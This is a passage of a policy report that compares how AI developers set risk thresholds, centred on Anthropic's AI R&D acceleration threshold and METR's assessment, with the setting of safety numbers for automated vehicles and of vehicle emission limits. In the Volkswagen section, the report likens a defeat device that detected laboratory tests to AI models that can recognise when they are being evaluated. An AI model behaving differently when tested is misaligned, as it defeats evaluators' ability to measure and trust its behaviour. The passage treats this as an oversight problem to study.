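| The same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

The larger figures do not contradict the smaller ones. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for training runs, and much of the extra code may add nothing to the next model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the gap between faster work and faster progress could be. Progress also comes from computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' work and the computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, so that algorithmic progress grows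 with the square root of each, researchers with the same computing power would need to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and the square root is an assumption.

#### Was the threshold met?

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. METR's central estimates roughly satisfy both conditions. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

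Anthropic's policy also requires the pace to be twice what the company would expect now without much help from AI, and METR's figures are less favourable on that test. If the old pace is set at 1, the new pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it, so AI has multiplied the pace by only about 1.6. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 for AI to have doubled it. METR considered a pace that high possible, so the evidence does not settle whether Anthropic had met the condition.

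Anthropic instead relied on a forecast to decide whether it had met the threshold. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then announced in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation, which cited the company's "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for later models, not its observations of existing ones. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast, which the policy allows, also gives Anthropic more time to prepare safeguards.

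The company that made the decision had the most to lose from new restrictions, which counts in favour of its honesty. But a company writing a prospectus has mixed incentives, because it can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk from investors, and news of rapid progress may also help sell the shares.

#### What a reader can check

An outsider can read the policy, take the AECI scores from METR's chart and fit different trend lines to them, as dprkay did. But the evidence for what caused the acceleration and what comes next is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's announcement relied on forecasts, and according to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes details of forecasts and bottlenecks, as well as estimates of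 algorithmic progress.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is credible, since details of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR depends on companies for access. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

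Even so, without METR's access, the public would have had only the August wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", and could not have known that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to the threshold.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks, scoring those of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, so readers could not judge the capability thresholds against a stated limit. Some companies have revised their frameworks since then, but Anthropic and OpenAI still give no figure for biological uplift.

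Developers describe their early thresholds as provisional. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the fullest case for this view. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The article quotes OpenAI calling its first thresholds "speculative" and Anthropic calling its commitments a "current best guess". Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of known accidents, but nobody had yet seen an AI-assisted biological attack or a model clearly capable of enabling one. Well-founded numbers might therefore be impossible until dangerous models existed, when the risk could already be high. On this view, demanding precise numbers would produce either false precision or no thresholds at all. Karnofsky would rather have companies publish rough commitments early and improve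 them, and have critics examine how often companies improve them and whether they resolve the open questions.

This is a good reason to accept a rough number, but a company should still explain how it chose the number and how wrong that number might be. Anthropic could publish 2.8 and 5 as provisional limits and show the calculation behind them. The argument has also weakened for some dangers since 2024. OpenAI now has a model that it considers Critical for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has months of data on AI-accelerated research. The argument remains strong for biological weapons, where risk estimates still rest on expert judgement.

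The developers' record is mixed by Karnofsky's own standard. Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly, while OpenAI has kept its April 2025 thresholds even after Astra reached the highest one.

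## How were the safety numbers for automated driving settled?

Well before the first AI safety frameworks, makers of automated vehicles began working on how safe a machine must be before it reaches the public. They have two advantages over AI developers: crashes are common enough to count, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. Even so, the field has agreed on only a few numbers, and the newest international rules rely less on fixed numbers than the 2020 rules did.

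### Mobileye's formula

In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), aimed to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash, though other drivers may still crash into it.

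One rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. It covers a bad case, in which the lead car suddenly brakes hard while the following car speeds up until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_own) − v_f² / (2 a_lead)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the following car and the lead car.
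- ρ is the following car's response time.
- a_accel is the most that the following car accelerates during that time.
- a_own is the least that it brakes afterwards.
- a_lead is the hardest braking it must expect from the lead car.

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the lead car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

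Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The following car covers 10.4 m before braking and 57.8 m while braking, and the lead car covers 25 m, so the gap must be about 43 m. If the following car is instead assumed to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 m and the gap nearly halves, to about 24 m.

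Mobileye did not propose values for these parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that a very high figure for the lead car's braking would cover almost every emergency but make normal traffic impossible, because in the extreme case a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. A lower figure lets traffic flow but allows crashes when the lead car brakes harder than assumed. The researchers wanted regulation to settle this trade-off. Mobileye's later paper, *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, instead proposed that industry and standards bodies agree on the values, "likely facilitated by regulators". Under either approach, Mobileye would have given up control of the numbers but kept its choice of formula, which determines which parameters need values.

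The 2017 paper did contain one number for overall safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. A footnote explained that air bags and aviation standards had inspired this figure, and gave one in a billion as the probability of a wing detaching in mid-air. An analogy with another industry is not evidence of what the public would accept on the roads. Testing the figure directly would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the software. This was the paper's main reason for preferring rules that engineers can check by proof, although the proof holds only while other drivers behave as the parameters assume.

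### A standard without values

The standards body IEEE took up the problem of the parameters in IEEE 2846, published in 2022. The standard describes common driving situations and lists what a developer must assume about other road users in each one. When a car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume a maximum for the lead vehicle's braking (a_lead in Mobileye's formula). Slides from shortly before publication gave this maximum only as a symbol (IEEE, 2022). The standard also has no pass or fail criteria for any situation, although the slides promoted it as the only one to offer "a framework for acceptable risk". Two companies could therefore both follow it and keep very different distances from the vehicle ahead.

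The working group had some reason not to fix values, because the right ones vary by place and type of road. It reviewed 30 technical documents for evidence on how people and vehicles move. Average walking speeds at crossings were between 1.5 and 2 m/s, but the highest figure for someone running into the road was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Researchers can measure how rarely pedestrians sprint into the road, but someone still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be to fall outside the standard. IEEE has since written a guide, IEEE 3321, on methods for choosing the values.

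The group's members included carmakers, ride services, suppliers, universities and governments. The chipmaker AMD and the self-driving company Aurora joined in 2020 (IEEE, 2021). Jack Weast of Intel, which had bought Mobileye in 2017, chaired the group for more than two years. After he stepped down in 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary (IEEE, 2022). These people understood the technology, but they worked for companies that the standard would affect. Leaving the values open may have suited those companies, because none had to accept a figure that its own cars might fail to meet.

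### The numbers in UN Regulation 157

Governments set the values in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems that steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without input from the driver. National delegations negotiated it in a UN forum for vehicle rules, where governments vote and trade associations can submit papers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an index of the documents, lists 118 from 2020. In one week that January, France and Germany circulated draft tests, Japan proposed thresholds for cars that cut in, and OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, commented on the braking thresholds and offered their own text. In February, Germany explained its reasons for the cut-in rule, and OICA submitted its own criteria two days later. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) records that the terms of the cut-in formula were still open at the February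 meeting.

Industry therefore had plenty of opportunity to influence the numbers. But outsiders can consult a record of who proposed what and when, which the AI developers' frameworks don't provide.

The cut-in rule uses time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the difference in their speeds. The system must avoid a crash if, at the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking,

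time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent a crash, and the 0.35 s allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of about 12 m. If a car cuts in closer than that, this rule does not require the system to avoid it. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the rule also applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s.

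The regulation sets following distance as a time gap, which rises to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) applies the same 1.6 s at all higher speeds, which gives 32 m at 20 m/s. Mobileye's formula gives almost the same distance if the following car brakes at 5 m/s² and the other example values stay the same. So a regulator who picks a time gap also implicitly makes an assumption about braking.

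#### The competent and careful driver

In situations that no specific rule covers, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation includes mathematical models of such a driver so that this can be tested. In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking. The driver brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below 2 s. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for these values. A document from the Japanese carmakers' association gives some of the background.

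A second model, from the European Commission's research centre, anticipates danger and brakes gently at first. Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. They reconstructed each event and replaced the driver's braking with each model's. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The second braked much earlier than the drivers, and Olleja and colleagues judged it overly careful.

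The comparison favours the real drivers because the sample includes only events in which they were not distracted and avoided a crash. But a competent and careful driver should not crash where ordinary volunteers stopped.

Alms and colleagues compared the models with the cut-in rule and with RSS in thousands of simulated cut-ins.

| Rule or model | Crashes at up to 60 km/h | Crashes at 70 to 130 km/h |
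|---|---|---|
| First driver model | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Cut-in rule | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Second driver model | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| Mobileye's RSS | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The percentages do not predict crashes on real roads, because the simulations include many extreme manoeuvres. But at low speeds the first "competent and careful" driver crashes more than four times as often as the second. Alms and colleagues also found cases where even a simple real system could do better than the regulation requires. They could not tell whether this was an oversight or was meant to let carmakers claim that their cars exceed the requirements.

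#### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h "in a first step". Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in 2020, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that 11 delegations, including China, France and the UK, were "rather supportive" that September. The proposal cannot have drawn on experience with approved cars, because the original regulation did not take effect until January 2021. The delegates sent the change for a vote in June 2022, and the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows that it took effect in January 2023.

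A car braking equally hard needs about 4.7 times as much distance to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h. The amended text partly addresses this by tying each system's maximum speed to what its sensors can detect. The forum had the expertise and a procedure for changing a number within a few years. But the 60 km/h limit seems to have been a cautious starting point that governments already planned to relax, not a measured boundary between safe and dangerous speeds.

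### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026, the same UN forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among the supporters. There are two versions of the rules because the US and some other countries do not belong to the agreement under which governments recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

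UN Regulation 185, the version of the rules for countries in that agreement, is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. According to a notice by the United Nations (2026), governments have six months from July 30, 2026 to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Its basic requirement is again that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. OICA welcomed the result, but China's delegate wanted more work and described national rules with more detailed provisions.

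Governments have not agreed on one way to measure the competent driver either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a draft that would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply the idea, without favoring any method. This makes sense for systems that must handle every kind of road, since no list of tests could cover them all, and the problems with the two driver models show how hard it is to write a good formula. The draft also gives much of the job of setting thresholds back to the companies. Unlike an AI developer, though, a carmaker under Regulation 185 must convince a government approval authority before it can sell the vehicle.

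### A number, a phrase and a recall

The European Union has gone further than the UN towards a numerical limit on risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, suggests in a footnote one death per 10 million hours of operation (10^-7 per hour) as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. The European Commission based this figure on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and trucks in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

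This figure is 100 times looser than Mobileye's target of one in a billion. It is also ten times stricter than Mobileye's estimate of the human rate, although both the figure and that estimate are supposed to reflect human driving. The EU data include vehicles with professional drivers, and Mobileye used rounded American statistics. Estimates of the human rate can therefore differ by a factor of ten depending on which drivers, vehicles and roads the analyst counts.

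The UK set its standard in words rather than as a number. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to become safer overall. Parliament made the value judgement about which kind of driver to use as the benchmark, and left ministers to work out the details after consultation. The standard excludes drunk or reckless drivers, so it is more demanding than the average of everyone on the road.

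The US has no federal number for how safely an automated system must drive, and companies can put one on the road without federal approval of its driving. They certify their own vehicles against the general safety standards. Since 2021, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and it can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. NHTSA can therefore act on evidence from the road instead of a forecast, but the public bears the risk while that evidence accumulates. That is tolerable when a typical failure injures a few people and engineers can correct the software afterwards, but it would be a poor way to find a threshold for an AI-assisted biological attack. NHTSA may be moving towards more checks in advance, since GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an October paper in which the regulator outlined possible chapters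 on automated driving, including one on safety cases.

### Is a human baseline easier to defend?

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is appealing because people already accept the risk of ordinary traffic, and anyone can understand the claim that a machine is safer than the driver it replaces. Crash records also make it possible to test that claim.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest published record. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself and chose the comparison group, but outsiders can check many of its crashes against the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. A gap this large is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of comparison group.

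The result does not show whether Waymo meets the EU's figure, because deaths are much rarer than injuries. At the 30 miles per hour that Mobileye assumed, 270 million miles is 9 million hours of driving. A fleet exactly at the EU's level would average 0.9 deaths in that time and would have about a 40% chance of none. To be 95% confident of meeting the figure, a company would need about 30 million hours, or 900 million miles, without a death. Waymo, which has one of the world's largest fleets, can therefore test a threshold for injuries much more easily than one for deaths.

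Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to relying on any single average. One of his arguments, made in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work, is that the average can improve while some people face more risk. In an invented example, human drivers injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while automated cars driven over the same distance injure 10 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 60%, but injuries to pedestrians, who never chose to use the technology, rise by 50%. A regulator could set a separate limit for each group, but each limit would take longer to test because there would be fewer crashes to measure it by.

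Koopman also asks which human driver the machine should beat. An average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars with poor brakes, so a new automated car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober person in a new car. The choice also matters legally, because British law and the UN rules refer to a careful driver, while crash statistics mostly cover careful and careless drivers alike. Waymo's 82% is large enough to suggest that its cars would also compare well with careful drivers, but the analysis does not measure that directly.

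Negligence is the objection that is hardest to answer with better statistics. A court would not excuse a person for running a red light because of 20 years of safe driving, and Koopman thinks a good average safety record should not excuse a manufacturer for a dangerous defect either. California's authorities applied much the same principle in November 2026 when they barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no collisions or injuries.

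## How were vehicle emission limits settled?

Harm from car exhaust is harder for a regulator to count than crashes, because it is spread across whole cities and often appears years later. To set a limit, someone has to decide how clean the air should be and then calculate from that how much each car may emit. In 1970 the US Congress itself set the limits in law, although no carmaker had shown that it could meet them.

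### A 90% cut by 1975

Until then, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) had based its exhaust limits on what was technically and economically feasible. That gave carmakers little reason to make cleaner cars feasible. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 instead based its limits on health. New cars in 1975 had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Cars built in 1976 also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (Greco, 1971) describes a June 1970 HEW report that gave safe levels for several pollutants. The safe level for carbon monoxide was 9 parts per million over eight hours, and Chicago had recorded 44. For nitrogen dioxide, it was 0.10 parts per million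 over one hour, and Los Angeles had recorded 0.69. If pollution falls in proportion to car emissions, Chicago needed to cut emissions by about 80% and Los Angeles by about 86%, before allowing for growing traffic.

HEW itself wanted larger cuts of 92.5% for carbon monoxide, 93.6% for nitrogen oxides and 99% for hydrocarbons, compared with cars that had no controls. Senator Thomas Eagleton said at a hearing that HEW had prepared these figures to support a 1969 agreement in which carmakers promised the White House large reductions by 1980, so that the air could meet health standards by 1990 (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, 1972).

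Greco sets HEW's planned limits beside those in the Act:

| Grams per mile | Cars without controls | HEW's proposed limit for 1980 | Limit under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 14.6 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Carbon monoxide | 116.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Congress had in effect taken HEW's health-based limits for 1980, rounded them to a single 90% cut and brought them forward by about five years. Because the 1970 limits were already well below the emissions of older cars, the 90% cut meant 98% less hydrocarbons and 97% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls emitted. The rounding, which had no basis in health evidence, made the carbon monoxide limit stricter than HEW thought health required and the limits for the other two pollutants slightly looser.

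There was less justification for the deadline. The Nixon administration's bill set a target of 1980, and Eagleton pushed for 1975. Russell Train, who later had to enforce the deadline as head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called it "arbitrary". *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, shows that the deadline's supporters partly agreed. Eagleton expected that Congress might have to amend the law within a few years, but feared that without a date the work would drag on until 2000. Senator Howard Baker wanted a "future arbitrary date" in the statute because it would spare the HEW secretary from being lobbied for extensions and exceptions.

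The senators held no hearings on whether carmakers could meet the deadline, and some of their evidence was informal. Daniels and colleagues report that a General Motors technician followed a committee lawyer into the restroom during a tense meeting and told him, "We can build whatever you tell us to build." Others anonymously sent the committee internal documents that undercut what the companies had told it. Senator John Sherman Cooper, the committee's senior Republican, said in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970), "I don't suppose anyone knows exactly whether they can make it or not." The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 0.

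### The carmakers ask for another year

Congress allowed the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet them and showed that the technology was not available. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest, and the EPA could not grant it if a study by the National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology existed.

General Motors argued for delay at the 1972 hearing. It had tested 380 experimental cars over 2.4 million miles and examined more than 600 catalysts, materials that convert exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. The law required cars to meet the limits for 50,000 miles. General Motors had run only a few systems that far, and none had met the limits throughout. The company also cited a government report that put the cost of emission controls from 1967 to 1985 at $95.1 billion and the benefits at no more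 than $46.3 billion. It had spent $182 million on reducing emissions in 1971, less than 1% of its annual sales of about $28 billion.

The carmakers also cited the National Academy of Sciences, which had concluded in January 1972 that the technology was not yet available. Eagleton objected that the academy had relied mainly on data from the carmakers. An independent assessor can check a company's reasoning, but the assessor's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the company has run nearly all the tests.

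The EPA refused the suspension in May 1972. It had data on 500 test cars, only one of which met the limits, and no car with a complete control system had run for 50,000 miles. The agency therefore predicted emissions with a formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA used a factor of about 0.8 for hydrocarbons, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The academy had used 2.5. One Chrysler test car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The prediction for such a car is 0.22 grams per mile with a factor of 0.8 and 0.68 with a factor of 2.5, and the legal limit was 0.41 under the test procedure the EPA had adopted. The choice of factor could therefore decide whether the technology counted as available.

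In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), four manufacturers challenged the EPA in the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that the agency could rely on a forecast, but had to show that its method was reliable enough to outweigh the test results. The EPA had not explained why emissions would fall with age or estimated how wrong its predictions might be. General Motors had hardly tested the type of catalyst that the EPA thought best, so the agency based its forecast for the company on a hypothetical car, using results from catalysts fitted mainly to Fords.

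The judges also compared the harm of wrongly refusing to suspend the limits for a year with the harm of wrongly agreeing to. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency should refuse when in doubt, because it could later relax a limit that proved impossible but probably could not withdraw a suspension. The court thought a wrong refusal would do more harm. New cars in 1974 already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons than cars without controls, so another year's delay would add little pollution, while a shutdown of the car industry would threaten about one in seven American jobs. Relaxing the limits at the last minute would also hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead. It would have prepared to build cleaner but worse-performing cars while its rivals had not.

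The same reasoning can lead to the opposite answer for frontier AI, because when a threshold guards against a mass-casualty attack, wrongly allowing a release may do far more damage than wrongly delaying one. The point about Ford applies to AI more directly, because a regulator that loosens a threshold when one developer cannot meet it penalises the developers that paid for safeguards.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not with the court's detailed review of the evidence. He wrote that he did not "know enough about dynamometer extrapolations" to judge the EPA's statistics. He wanted judges to make the agency disclose its method and let opponents challenge that method before the agency decided, so that other experts could find errors.

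The court sent the case back to the EPA but left the 90% cut in place. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, then chose a compromise (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). He suspended the limits for a year but set interim limits, which in California were strict enough to require a catalytic converter on every new passenger car. California accounted for about a tenth of national sales, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce the converters before they had to fit them everywhere.

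In *The 1970 Clean Air Act*, Edmund Muskie (1973), who had led the work on the bill, told the Senate that by June 1973 the EPA's acting head considered the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits technically feasible. General Motors said in 1973 that it could not fit catalysts to its 1975 models. By 1975 it had them in 85% of its cars, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record. The company knew the engineering better than anyone, but it also had a reason to be pessimistic.

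The original deadline still slipped by years. EPA's *Milestones in Mobile Source Air Pollution Control and Regulations* dates the first new cars to meet the amended standards to 1981, a year later than HEW's original target. But the 1975 deadline got converters onto the road six years before that, and carmakers might have missed a 1980 target too. Ann Carlson, in Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026), writes that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970 and gives the catalytic converter much of the credit.

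Congress examined some of the evidence only after it had passed the law. In June 1973, Muskie and three colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the data supported the health standards, how large the standards' safety margins were, and which groups of people the standards protected. By then, the EPA had begun to doubt its measurements of nitrogen oxides. Congress later loosened the nitrogen oxide limit more than the limits for other pollutants, from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile, in amendments that EPA's *Milestones* dates to 1977.

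### How 80 became 168

Engineers could meet Europe's limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, 80 milligrams per kilometre, in a laboratory, but many of the cars emitted several times as much on the road. The European Commission therefore developed a road test, in which a car carries portable measuring equipment through ordinary traffic.

The Commission also had to decide how far a road result could exceed the laboratory limit. It set the maximum by multiplying the limit by a "conformity factor". It first proposed a factor of 1.6, falling later to 1.2. The carmakers' association ACEA wanted higher factors and more time, and several governments pressed for a looser rule. On October 28, 2015, a committee of officials from the member states accepted 2.1, falling to 1.5 from 2020 for new types of car and a year later for all new cars. The Netherlands voted against this because it wanted stricter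 limits. A motion in the European Parliament to veto the rule failed by six votes in February 2016.

According to EUbusiness, the official reason for the allowance was "statistical and technical uncertainties". Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so a car that really emits 80 milligrams might give a higher reading. But this explains only part of the allowance. A factor of 2.1 permits 168 milligrams, 88 above the limit. The permanent factor of 1.5 permits 120, so measurement error accounts for at most 40 of the extra 88. The other 48 were meant to give manufacturers time to adapt, a concession that BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* attributes to industry lobbying.

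Even the 40-milligram allowance for measurement error involved a value judgement. If a reading can be wrong by 50% in either direction, a regulator who mainly wants to protect the public should require readings well below the 80-milligram limit. The Commission instead allowed readings above the limit, so that a compliant car would not fail by mistake. Safety margins in AI frameworks are meant to favour protecting the public.

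As the equipment and the evidence about its errors improved, the Commission lowered the permanent factor to 1.43 in 2018 and to 1.1 in 2023. This reduced the permitted reading from 120 milligrams to about 114 and then to 88. A narrower allowance was therefore achievable, but 1.1 might not have been fair with the equipment of 2015.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the rule in court. They argued that the factor changed the emission limit itself, which the Commission had no right to do (Tatì, 2019). The EU's legislators had set the 80 milligrams, and the Commission could only fill in technical details. The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed and annulled the looser limits (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). It gave the Commission 12 months to amend the rule, according to ClientEarth's *Cities as the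 new environmental watchdog in the EU*.

The case also depended on whether the cities had the right to sue. Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and others* recounts that the cities argued the rule would stop them from restricting polluting cars, while the Commission replied that it did not directly concern them. The General Court sided with the cities on this too, but Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the regulation did not limit the cities' power over local traffic, so they could not challenge it. It set aside the 2018 judgment without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. A technical rule can therefore loosen a threshold set by elected legislators, and the people exposed to the pollution may have no direct way to contest it.

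### A car that recognised the test

The committee voted on the conformity factor less than six weeks after US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. The discovery began with a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars built for the stricter American limits were clean on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University drove three cars with portable measuring equipment and published the results in 2014. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed in a California laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

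Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. When officials refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its software contained a "defeat device". The EPA announced this on September 18, 2015. The software used signals such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running to detect a laboratory test. It turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them afterwards. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

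The emission limit was sound, and a stricter one would not have helped, because the test was so predictable that the software in Volkswagen's cars could detect it. Developers now face the same problem with AI models. The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating because regulators could keep its new cars off the market.

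A European Parliament committee of inquiry reported in 2017 on why Europe's authorities had not found the device first. The gap between laboratory and road emissions had been known for about a decade, and EU law had banned defeat devices, yet no national authority had searched for them. The inquiry found maladministration by both the Commission and the member states. It criticised the Commission for not pressing governments to enforce the ban and for taking so long over a road test, a delay it blamed partly on governments. The authorities had the power and much of the evidence, but each relied on someone else to act. In response, a 2018 law required governments to check cars already on the market and allowed the Commission to run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

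### Limits on the air itself

The US also limits pollution in outdoor air, and there it more deliberately separates the choice of limits from the choice of how to meet them. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The agency must review them every five years, with advice from a committee of outside scientists. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these levels. States can consider cost later, when they decide how to meet them.

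This keeps cost out of a judgement about health, but the head of the EPA still chooses the number. In 2008 the scientific committee unanimously recommended an ozone limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, and the EPA chose 75. Because the committee's advice was public, anyone could see the difference and ask the agency to defend it. The EPA has also often missed the five-year deadline, and has sometimes acted only after a court ordered it to.

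### The rules in 2026

American limits on greenhouse gases from cars have proved much less durable than the 1970 limits on smog. They depended on a 2009 EPA finding that these gases endanger public health, not on numbers in a statute. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew that finding and repealed the greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and states and environmental groups sued. The repeal did not change the federal limits on nitrogen oxides and other smog-forming pollutants. In June 2025 Congress had already revoked California's permission to enforce several stricter vehicle rules, including its plan to phase out new petrol cars, and California challenged the revocation in court.

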